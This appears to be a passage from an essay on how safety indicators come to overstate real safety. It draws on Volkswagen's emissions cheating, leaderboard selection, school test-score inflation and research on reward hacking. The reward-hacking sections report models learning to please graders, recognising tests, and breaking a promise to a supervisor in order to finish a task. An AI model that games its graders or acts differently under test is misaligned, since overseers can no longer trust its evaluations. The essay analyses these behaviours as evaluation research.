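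The study prompted regulators to question the company. Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, that its employees gave false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems, while appearing to cooperate. California's regulator kept asking more specific questions and ran more tests, and US regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers. Two weeks later, Volkswagen admitted installing a defeat device, the legal term for software that does this.

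The statement of facts contains evidence that the manipulation was deliberate. In 2006, supervisors realised they could not build a diesel that both met the new US limit and appealed to enough customers. Engineers instead designed software that recognised the official test from its pattern of speeds and reduced the emissions controls at other times. One engineer warned colleagues by email that a version borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating and unusable as it stood. Others also objected. In November 2006, a supervisor heard what the software was for, approved it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

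Later decisions are even harder to explain as innocent. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. Volkswagen then made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. It told customers that the update was for their benefit. As the company prepared to confess in 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them.

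Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The on-road tests made the company's explanations implausible, but the emails, meetings and software design showed what its staff had meant to do.

### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI concerns a ranking of capability and popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows users answers from two anonymous models to the same question and ranks the models by users' votes. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many variants of a model privately, then publish only the best one's score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

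If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, that is a gain of about 20 points. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the Arena's data, compared with about 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. Developers can train on this data, so unequal access gives some of them an advantage even if none of them is dishonest.

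LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and its account of private testing. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, that other developers could submit variants too, and that testing helps developers find the version people like best. The last point is reasonable, because if the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one produces a better model as well as a better score. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is an indicator gap, and fresh votes after release should gradually remove it. The reply doesn't settle whether readers of the leaderboard understood that one company's entry might be the best of 27 variants and another's might be its only attempt.

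Meta also entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's ranking. In April 2025 it advertised the near-top rank that this "experimental" chat version had earned, but the released version later ranked far lower. Meta had disclosed the "experimental" label, though not prominently, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was a senior insider, so his account is evidence of deliberate selection, although he had by then left Meta and was critical of its direction.

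### Has a frontier developer manipulated a safety indicator?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a frontier developer deliberately manipulating a safety indicator, whether by falsifying a safety score, training a model to recognise a safety test in order to mislead people, or hiding a bad result to earn a better safety rating. In the Llama 4 episode, a frontier developer entered a specially tuned model in a capability ranking. This makes deliberate manipulation of safety tests easier to take seriously as a possibility, but does not prove it.

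Other facts about AI developers are easy to mistake for evidence of manipulation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found that AI agents cheat on ordinary work, but a model's cheating does not mean that its developer cheated. Several companies have weakened their safety pledges, but in published documents that anyone could compare with the earlier versions.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Volkswagen sold cars with its software from the 2009 model year until 2015, in an industry with mandatory government tests. The investigators in all three cases could also get data that outsiders to AI companies often can't. The health inspectorate had the recorded times of individual calls, Jacob and Levitt had every pupil's answers, and anyone could buy or hire a Volkswagen and drive it. Outsiders can likewise try many released models on new tasks, which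 might expose a gap between the models' test results and their behaviour elsewhere, but they rarely see the logs of a developer's own safety tests or a list of the results it chose not to publish.

### Which traces point to intent

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they were being tested, which was damning because someone had to write the code for it. The same behaviour in an AI model is weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation, because a model trained to behave well in test-like situations may learn to tell them from real ones even if nobody at the company wanted that. An investigator can check for the difference by giving the model the same task with and without the cues that reveal a test. To find out whether the developer intended it, the investigator would need to know what the developer rewarded in training and what its staff knew about the results.

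Clustering at a threshold can come from rounding or from real effort on borderline cases. Rounding also produces spikes at other round numbers, and an independent clock can show whether borderline cases finished in time. But looking for clustering requires a lot of data. An ambulance service answers thousands of calls, while a developer may publish only a handful of safety scores a year. If two of those scores narrowly meet a limit, that could easily be chance.

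Undisclosed selection is an ordinary part of building a model. Engineers discard runs because a server failed or a grader had a bug, and they try many versions to find a good one. The timing and consistency of their reasons help to separate honest selection from manipulation. A team that wrote its rules for discarding runs before it saw any scores had little chance to choose runs by their scores. Good faith is harder to believe if the team discarded low-scoring runs for faults that it ignored in high-scoring ones.

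Internal documents are the most direct evidence of intent, but they need careful reading. An employee who writes in an email that a test is misleading may be honestly trying to fix it, as the warning about "pure" cycle-beating partly shows. Whoever published the score may also never have seen the email. Companies delete old files for routine reasons, but deleting them just before an order to preserve evidence, as Volkswagen's employees did, is much more incriminating.

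These traces are most persuasive together, provided that their innocent explanations are unrelated. A class's scores might jump by luck, and its students might give similar answers because they all studied the same unit on fractions. Both happening in one class for these separate reasons would be a coincidence, whereas cheating would explain both. An investigator could reason the same way on finding that a model behaves differently under test and that its developer left out the results showing this.

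It is often easier to prove what a developer knew after someone told it that its safety score was inflated than what it intended when it produced the score. A developer might produce an inflated score in good faith. But if an outside tester then sends it convincing evidence of the problem and it keeps advertising the score, it is knowingly misleading people.

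## How good-faith effort drifts toward what is measured

An honest team can create as large a gap as a dishonest one between a safety indicator and actual safety, without leaving evidence such as altered records or incriminating emails. Its members may focus on work that raises the score, come to treat the score as the goal, or keep whichever methods happened to score well. Training can also push a model toward scoring well rather than being safe, even when its developer wants the opposite.

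### Where the effort goes

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks leads the worker to spend more time on them and less on the others. In one example, which resembles Campbell's, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to test. A school can therefore do better by paying teachers a fixed wage, even if the test measures basic skills well.

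Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. Their worker is an AI agent and their employer is its designer, but the same mathematics fits a team of engineers working towards a safety score. Quality has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Effort is limited and has diminishing returns. Let w be the true value of a dimension and r the weight that the evaluation gives it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the evaluation, as opposed to the goal itself, drives behaviour. The agent then acts as if each dimension had this effective weight:

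- Measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Wang and Huang stress the words "as if". The model requires only that behaviour fits these weights, so nobody has to calculate them or even know about them.

Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable kinds of safety: the model's behavior in short tasks, which a public test covers, and its behavior in long projects, which no test covers. Quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. A team that cared only about safety would spend 5 units on each and reach a quality of 2.24 in both.

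Now let the score and the goal pull equally hard, so that λ is 0.5, and set w and r to 1. The measured dimension has an effective weight of 1 and the unmeasured one 0.5. The team's preferred split is the one at which a little more effort would bring the same weighted gain on either side:

1/(2√e₁) = 0.5/(2√e₂)

This makes e₁ four times e₂, so the team spends 8 units on short tasks and 2 on long projects. Measured quality rises from 2.24 to 2.83, and unmeasured quality falls from 2.24 to 1.41. The total falls 5%, from 4.47 to 4.24. An outsider who takes the score as a sign of overall safety sees a 26% improvement.

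The next table shows what happens as the score's pull, λ, gets stronger.

| Pull of the score (λ) | Effort: measured / unmeasured | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.5 / 4.5 | 2.35 | 2.12 | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | −5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 / 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.31 | −23% |

A weak pull does almost no harm, and most of the damage comes as the pull strengthens. At λ = 0.1 the measured quality is 5% higher and the total barely changes, because near the best split a unit of effort is worth about the same on either side. A team that starts to use a score as a rough guide therefore has little reason to worry, and its early experience will tend to confirm that the score is useful.

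Wang and Huang prove the general result by comparing each dimension's effective weight with its true value. The ratio of the two is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. Since the budget is fixed, only relative weights matter, so effort moves away from the unmeasured dimensions. They conclude that reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

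The proof rests on four assumptions: quality has more than one dimension, the evaluation misses at least one of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited. Wang and Huang believe that no one working on AI alignment could deny these. But a company's limit on effort may not be fixed, because managers may respond to a published safety score by hiring more safety staff. With weights of 1 on measured quality and 0.5 on unmeasured quality, total quality returns to its old level once effort grows from 10 units to about 11.1, though unmeasured quality does not recover until effort reaches 25. An indicator can therefore shift effort away from what it doesn't measure and still leave users safer overall.

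Work on a measured dimension can also improve related qualities that aren't measured. Wang and Huang accept this, but say that it weakens the distortion without eliminating it. In some cases it does eliminate the distortion. Suppose that each unit of effort on short tasks also does half a unit's work on long projects. The best plan is then to spend all 10 units on short tasks, as a team following the score would do. The size of this spillover in practice depends on the work. Teaching a model to report its own mistakes might help well beyond the test, but adjusting it to one test's answer format would not.

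The result also fails if the evaluation covers everything that matters, which a single overall verdict on each task could in principle do. Wang and Huang correctly reply that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But if that number reflected every dimension at its true value, it would be the goal itself, and following it would do no harm. The practical difficulty is that a grader cannot weigh a dimension it fails to notice.

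Graders are likely to miss more as agents acquire more tools, because tools can interact. If every pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, an agent with 10 tools has 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and one with 20 tools has 210. A tester who checked 20 of the 55 and then 40 of the 210 would go from 36% coverage to 19%, despite doing twice as many checks. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking will grow without bound. The argument that coverage falls is convincing, but the conclusion about harm needs more support, since many untested combinations may seldom come up or do little damage.

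### When people mistake the measure for the goal

The team in the worked example still gives some weight to what the test leaves out, but over time it may stop doing so. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this "surrogation", in which managers act as though an imperfect measure were the thing it stands for. In Wang and Huang's terms, λ drifts towards 1 without anyone deciding that it should. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss in the example grows from 5% to 23%.

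Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. They based the predictions on attribute substitution, a theory from psychology that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A safety team, for example, might try to judge whether its model is safe but only judge whether it passed the test.

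Later experiments have looked at what makes surrogation better or worse:

- Taking part in choosing a strategy reduced surrogation, according to *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*.
- Pay turned out to be unnecessary. In the experiment that *Surrogation* describes, the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate.
- Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, scanned people's brains while they thought about measures and about objectives. The difference in activity resembled the difference between processing concrete and abstract words. More activity and longer response times went with less surrogation.

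The finding about pay matters most for AI developers because ending bonuses for safety scores would remove one incentive to cheat, but it might not stop a well-meaning team that receives no bonus from confusing the score with safety.

These studies extend the 2012 experiments rather than repeating them exactly, so they are weaker confirmation than replications would be. They also concern business strategy, and AI safety researchers might be less prone to surrogation, since most of them know Goodhart's law by name. But these researchers use unusually concrete numbers to test work on an unusually abstract goal, and that kind of contrast seems to encourage surrogation.

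Surrogation changes how a team responds to bad news. Suppose a customer reports that a model with an excellent score deleted files during a long project. A team that ran out of time to test long projects will recognise a problem it had put off. A team that has come to equate the score with safety may treat the report as an oddity, because it sincerely believes the score shows that the model is safe.

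### Selection without planning

Poor methods can spread even among people who never lose sight of the goal. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of scientific laboratories, in which nobody cheats, shows how far this can go. Each laboratory has a level of statistical power, W, and a level of effort, e, which is the care it takes to avoid false alarms. Its rate of false positives is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

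More effort lowers this rate but leaves time for fewer studies. Laboratories gain mainly by publishing positive results. The laboratories that gain the most are the most likely to produce new ones, which copy their methods with small random changes.

The simulation starts with statistical power (W) at 0.8 and effort (e) at 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%, the usual standard in many sciences. Careful laboratories then publish less than careless ones and leave fewer successors, so average effort falls. At the lowest effort the model allows, e = 1, the false-positive rate is 67%. If one in ten of the hypotheses that laboratories test is true, that drop in effort raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%.

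Success in the simulation depends almost entirely on output, so the simulation shows that this process can happen but not how fast it happens in real laboratories or companies. An AI developer has some protection, because a bad enough public failure may hurt it more than a good score helped. But this only applies to failures that people notice and trace back to the method.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents themselves. It treats the copies of a model, or its successive versions, as a population in which people keep some and discard others. All copies face the same situation at the same time, so a population in which every copy makes the unrewarded choice dies out. Take an assistant that can either send a document or withhold it. Suppose that people reward sending on 70% of occasions, and that only the copies that made the rewarded choice survive to be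 copied again. If a share f of the copies sends the document, then the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.7, so selection favours an assistant that sends the document 70% of the time, whether or not people were right to approve so often. The assistant does not need to know what people approve of, because selection has removed the versions that behaved otherwise.

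Selection can also take place inside a single analysis, as *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains. A dishonest researcher might run 20 analyses and report the best one. An honest researcher might run only one, but make sensible decisions about what to exclude and what to compare after looking at the data. Different data would have led to different decisions that seemed just as sensible. The researcher therefore had many chances to find something, and a standard significance test exaggerates the evidence because it assumes the plan was fixed in advance. Having never tried the alternatives, the researcher can easily and sincerely believe there were none.

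Something similar can happen when a team checks its safety results. Imagine that a model cheats in 80 of 1,000 test runs. The automated grader misses 20 of these and wrongly flags 20 honest runs, so it still reports the correct total of 80. The team thinks 8% looks high, so it reads every flagged run, removes the 20 false alarms and publishes a rate of 6%. Each correction is right, but nobody reads the 920 unflagged runs, so the 20 missed cases remain uncounted and the published rate is two percentage points too low. The team could catch this error by checking a sample of the unflagged runs just as carefully, but that step is easy to forget when the result is pleasing.

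The harm from selecting on a score depends on the kind of errors in the score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model a score as the sum of the goal and an error, without assuming that anyone wants to mislead. They study what happens to the goal as the score needed for selection rises.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, raising the threshold keeps improving the goal. When the goal has twice the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, each extra point on the threshold eventually adds about two-thirds of a point of average real quality. The score is almost useless for telling which of the very highest scorers is best, but as a group they are still much better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

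The outcome is much worse if huge errors are fairly common and tend to occur where quality is low. Stricter selection then favours cases with huge errors and drives quality towards its minimum. In one version of the example, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to about a quarter.

A developer choosing among a few similar models is probably closer to the benign case. A developer searching through thousands of variants may be closer to the bad one, because one variant may have happened to learn a trick that the grader scores as perfect. Such a trick causes the kind of large scoring error that goes with low quality. Both developers could follow the same honest rule of releasing the model with the best score.

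### Training a model to please its grader

Training is a thorough search of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually an automated one) scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives high scores to behaviour its designers did not want, training will strengthen that behaviour too. The engineers may not expect this, and sometimes they do not know what they are grading, as when they accidentally include a model's written reasoning in what the grader scores.

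*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two results of this process that are easy to confuse. In reward-hacking, a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. One well-known early AI agent, which learned to spin a boat in circles for points, hacked its reward without knowing that rewards existed. Conversely, a model might consider faking a test result but do the work properly because it decides the grader would notice. That model is reward-seeking even though its behaviour is exactly what the developer wanted.

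Reward-seeking matters for safety indicators because a test may be unable to detect it. A model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that pursues its developer's aims will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, but differently when the grader is wrong or absent. A safety score could therefore be accurate for every situation in the test and misleading about others.

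*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model puts a grader's wishes ahead of other parties'. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what different parties wanted. One copy might learn that graders favour one style of code and users another, while a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it learned that graders favour, the model is putting the grader's wishes first.

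Later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed much less during training when the conflict in the documents was between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and the law. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader valued finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader valued honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An outsider who tested the late version only when it believed the grader valued honesty would have concluded that the model was honest.

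The increase was clear on only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The versions tested had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used. An independent study, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Training can therefore produce reward-seeking but does not always do so, and it is still unclear which features of a training run determine whether it does.

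In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for questions of this kind. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Varied training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that fools one grader increases reward only on that grader's tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can increase it on all of them. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it was very rare at the start. Adding more kinds of tasks is also a natural way to stop a model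 from learning narrow tricks, so a team could do it in good faith and end up with a model that is better at pleasing graders in general.

Reward-seeking may still be avoidable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model that wants to do its job well can also earn high rewards, especially if developers reduce the conflict between what they reward and what they intend.

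Some of the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. This looks a lot like intent, but a model's aims are separate from its developer's. If a model learns to satisfy graders while its developer is trying to make it honest, the developer did not produce the gap on purpose, though the developer may still have been careless.

### Should a competent team have seen it coming?

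AI researchers often quote Goodhart's law, and Wang and Huang argue that designers can predict before release which kinds of quality an agent will neglect. A critic could conclude that any competent team that keeps using a score knows the score will mislead people, and that calling the result structural Goodhart is a polite way of describing a choice.

The critic is right that ignorance of the general problem is no longer much of an excuse. But someone can know that scores tend to drift without knowing that a particular score overstates safety, let alone by how much. An author can be sure that a long book contains a mistake somewhere and still believe every sentence in it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowledge would require practical certainty that this particular score overstates safety. Someone who knows about Goodhart's law in general is usually aware only of a risk. Disregarding that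 risk may be reckless, depending on how large it is and how good the reasons are for taking it.

A team that foresees this drift also has no obvious response to it. In the worked example, a developer that keeps dividing its effort equally scores 2.24, while a rival that follows the test scores 2.83. Customers who see only the score will prefer the rival, although its model is less safe overall. The careful developer could explain why its score is lower, but a worse developer could offer the same explanation. If the careful developer loses enough customers, it may be unable to pay for its safety work. Following the test is still a choice, but it is not a choice to deceive anyone, and a developer that does so can say openly what the test leaves out.

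Foresight can also fade, because the people who understood a score's weaknesses when they adopted it may move to other jobs and leave it to colleagues who have only ever known the number. Research on surrogation suggests precautions such as using several measures and involving staff in choosing the goals behind them. A team that knew about these precautions and skipped them would be harder to excuse than one that tried them and still drifted toward the measure.

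The objection is weaker for reward-seeking, because developers had few ways to check for it. They could suspect that training was teaching a model to please its grader, but such a model can look the same as one that shares their aims. Højmark and colleagues also report that models can recognise a question about a conflict between graders and users as a test and give the answer they predict the testers want. Their method avoids stating the conflict in the prompt, but it requires retraining copies of the model, which outsiders cannot do without access to it.

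The critic's case is strongest when a check is easy and the team has a specific reason to run it. Suppose a developer's score keeps improving while customers increasingly complain about failures in long projects. The developer could write a few dozen new tasks of that kind, or draw them at random from real use, and find out within days whether the improvement extends to them. If the score holds up, the developer has good grounds for its confidence. But a developer that has read the complaints and decides not to check can no longer blame the drift on the incentives alone.

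## Real improvement that does not extend beyond the test

Training can make a model safer in every situation a test covers without changing its behavior anywhere else. This narrow improvement differs from diverted effort, where a team improves what a test measures by neglecting the rest, because nothing needs to get worse. The score is an accurate measure of how the model did on the test, and the error is to infer from it how the model will behave elsewhere.

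### A gain of 40 points that is worth 10

Suppose people use a model in 100 kinds of situation, all equally common, and a safety test covers 25 of them. At first the model behaves safely in 15 of the tested situations and 45 of the 75 untested ones, or 60% of each. After more training, it behaves safely in all 25 tested situations, so its score rises from 60% to 100%. If its behavior in the other 75 has not changed, it now behaves safely in 70 of the 100 situations, up from 60. The score has risen by 40 percentage points and safety by 10, so the indicator gap is 30 points.

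The size of the gap depends on how much the test covers and how far the improvement spreads. Let c be the share of situations in the test, g the gain in the score, and s the share of that gain that carries over to the untested situations. Then

true gain = g[c + (1 − c)s]

indicator gap = g(1 − c)(1 − s).

The table applies this to the example, with a last row for diverted effort, where s is negative.

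| What happens in the 75 untested situations | Safe behaviour there | Safe behaviour overall | Indicator gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gain carries over | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Half of it carries over | 80% | 85% | 15 points |
| None of it carries over | 60% | 70% | 30 points |
| The team neglects them and behaviour gets worse | 44% | 58% | 42 points |

The developer would publish a score of 100% in all four rows. Outsiders might be able to estimate c by comparing the test with records of how people use the model. They can't work out s from the score, and would need a second test built from different situations to estimate it.

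When none of the gain carries over to untested situations, users are still better off than before, provided they don't change what they do. But a customer who sees a score of 100% may stop supervising the model, which still behaves unsafely in 40% of the untested situations. The training could then leave that customer worse off, even though it made the model safer in the tested situations and no less safe in the others.

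### Learning the material and learning the test

Schools are the best-studied case. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008), an education researcher at Harvard, imagines a magazine that wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. It can't test every word, so it picks 40. If someone teaches applicants those 40 words just before the test, most will score well whatever the size of their vocabulary. The test has no flaw and the applicants really do know the words, but their scores no longer show who has the larger vocabulary. Koretz's term for this kind of indicator gap is "score inflation". In Koretz's view, only the conclusions people draw from a test's scores can be valid or invalid, not the test itself.

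Koretz distinguishes seven ways of preparing pupils for a test. Teaching more, working harder and finding better methods usually produce real learning, up to a point, while cheating produces none. Reallocation shifts time and effort towards the content of the test. Koretz counts aligning lessons with official standards as reallocation too. Coaching focuses on incidental details, such as how the questions look.

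Reallocation and coaching inflate scores differently. A pupil who spends the year studying the algebra on the test will know that algebra, even if they know little geometry. After coaching, a score can overstate even what a pupil knows about the tested material. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives an example from New York, where the state test repeatedly asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers in scientific notation. A teacher could tell them to choose the number with the biggest exponent and, if two tied, the one with the bigger number in front. Pupils could then answer correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

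The same distinction applies to AI. One model might learn to admit its mistakes in the 25 tested situations, while another learns to behave well whenever a prompt has the test's usual layout. Only the first has improved, though narrowly. A tester could tell them apart by rewording the questions, since the first model should still pass and the second may not. The tester would also need new situations to find out how far the first model's improvement extends.

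Narrow teaching works only if people can predict what will be in the test, and test designers have honest reasons for making tests predictable. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, points out that if this year's test shares no questions with any earlier one, nobody can tell whether pupils have improved or the test has got easier. Designers therefore reuse questions, often a fifth or more of the previous year's, and write new ones in formats that have worked before. Koretz describes a New York standard on percentages that the state tested with 12 questions over five years, 11 of which took one of two forms. A public safety benchmark is even more predictable if it keeps every question the same so that people can compare this year's models with last year's.

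### How an audit test measures the gap

To measure score inflation, Koretz and other researchers compare gains on the test that matters to schools with gains on a second test of the same subject, called an audit measure. If pupils have learned the subject, their scores should rise on both tests, because each test covers only a sample of it. If they have mainly learned what is on the first test, their scores should rise less on the second.

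Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard published the first such study in 1991. It was a randomised experiment in a district that had changed its tests four years earlier. Koretz reports that third-grade maths scores were half a school year too high. The teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced no formal penalties.

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test with rewards and sanctions for schools. Its legislature required the test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils in each state takes, with no direct consequences for their schools. This made Kentucky unusually suitable for an audit, because the two tests were supposed to cover the same material and differences in content were therefore a less likely explanation for any divergence in scores. According to Koretz, fourth-grade reading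 scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77% of the original group, but did not rise at all on NAEP. In maths, gains over three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, the same ratio as in the worked example.

Teachers in Kentucky had a similar impression. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that they attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. This makes the gap harder to classify. A teacher who drills pupils knowing that the gain will overstate their learning is engaging in strategic Goodhart as defined here, even without wishing to deceive parents. But some of the gain may have come from pupils getting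 used to an unfamiliar kind of test, based mainly on written answers and practical tasks. Koretz accepts that a little coaching can make scores more accurate in such cases, because the first year's scores may have been too low.

An audit measure can also mislead if the group it covers changes. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose by a statistically significant 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils left out of the average because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal education statistics agency. Leaving out more pupils who would have done badly raises the average even if no one has learned more. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the researcher used the excluded pupils' state test results to estimate how they would have done,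 and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Someone testing AI models could face the same problem if a new model refused or crashed on more of the audit tasks and the tester dropped those runs.

### Average gaps across the states

Kentucky is an extreme case. Andrew Ho found in 2007 that scores on state tests had risen faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It compares 628 two-year changes on state tests between 2009 and 2024 with changes on NAEP in the same state, subject and grade. It excludes periods when a state changed its test and the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022.

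State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. This difference is small, roughly that between the 50th and the 52nd percentile, but it can change whether schools appear to be improving. In the periods since 2015, the states reported an average gain of 0.041 while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. The gap varied, and in 2011–13 there was none.

The gap probably has more than one cause. Some of it could be inflation, but state tests may also follow the state's curriculum more closely, in which case pupils may have learned things that NAEP does not cover. For that reason, reardon and colleagues describe the gap without assigning it a cause. Neal writes of the wider literature that a divergence between two tests is never definitive proof of inflation, because their content is never identical. Neal adds, however, that many of the results are hard to explain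 credibly without inflation.

The 2026 paper also shows that an inflated score can still be useful. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade, so much of the change it records over two years is noise. State tests cover almost everyone. The researchers therefore used the historical relationship between the two to predict true changes on NAEP from state scores alone:

predicted NAEP change = average NAEP change + k × (state change − average state change)

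In the data since 2015, k is about 0.22, so if a state reports a gain 0.10 standard deviations above the average, the best guess is that its NAEP gain is about 0.02 above the average. These discounted predictions had a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the changes that NAEP recorded. A buyer of AI systems could discount a developer's safety scores in the same way if there were enough past audits to estimate the discount. There are probably too few now, and a discount estimated from old models might not hold for new ones.

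### Cheating or ordinary teaching?

Researchers have argued since the late 1980s about whether inflated test scores come from dishonesty. The dispute began with John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia who was surprised that the state's pupils scored above the national average on a commercial test despite doing poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that elementary pupils in all of them scored above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average.

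Most states could score above the national average without any cheating, because test publishers set that average by testing one group of pupils, and achievement could have risen since. Cannell listed outdated averages among the possible causes but mainly blamed cheating and lax security. School districts bought the tests, gave them to their own pupils and could even score the answers themselves. Many used the same version year after year, and teachers could look at the questions beforehand.

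Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, defends this explanation. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that high stakes cannot have caused the inflation because all but one of Cannell's tests had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Koretz replies in effect that stakes can be high without formal consequences if teachers feel substantial pressure to raise scores. Phelps objects that this definition is so broad that it makes every published test high-stakes. His complaint about the term is reasonable, but it doesn't make his argument sound. As Phelps says, administrators used rising scores to advertise their own performance, so the scores affected reputations and were already targets.

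Phelps also reanalysed Cannell's data. The figures below show how far states' average scores were above the 50th percentile, adjusted for each state's performance on NAEP.

| Group of states | Points above the 50th percentile | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| With high-stakes tests | 11.4 | 13 |
| Without high-stakes tests | 8.2 | 12 |
| Lax security | 10.6 | 12 |
| Moderate security | 9.7 | 5 |
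| Tight security | 8.9 | 6 |

Phelps notes that the difference between states with and without high-stakes tests is not statistically significant, and takes the security figures as support for Cannell. But that difference is 3.2 points, while the difference between states with lax and tight security is only 1.7. Eight of the ten states with tight security also had high-stakes tests, so tight security may have hidden some of the effect of stakes. There are too few states to settle the question.

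A stronger objection concerns the audits themselves. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps accepts that score inflation is real and common, but says that every test Koretz found to be inflated also had lax security. NAEP uses its own staff to run the test and keeps its questions secure, so it differs from most state tests in security as well as stakes. Either difference could explain a gap in scores. Phelps adds that thousands of high-stakes tests with tight security show no sign of inflation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test that nobody has audited will show no sign of inflation, and Koretz says that policymakers usually have no incentive to make studies of inflation possible.

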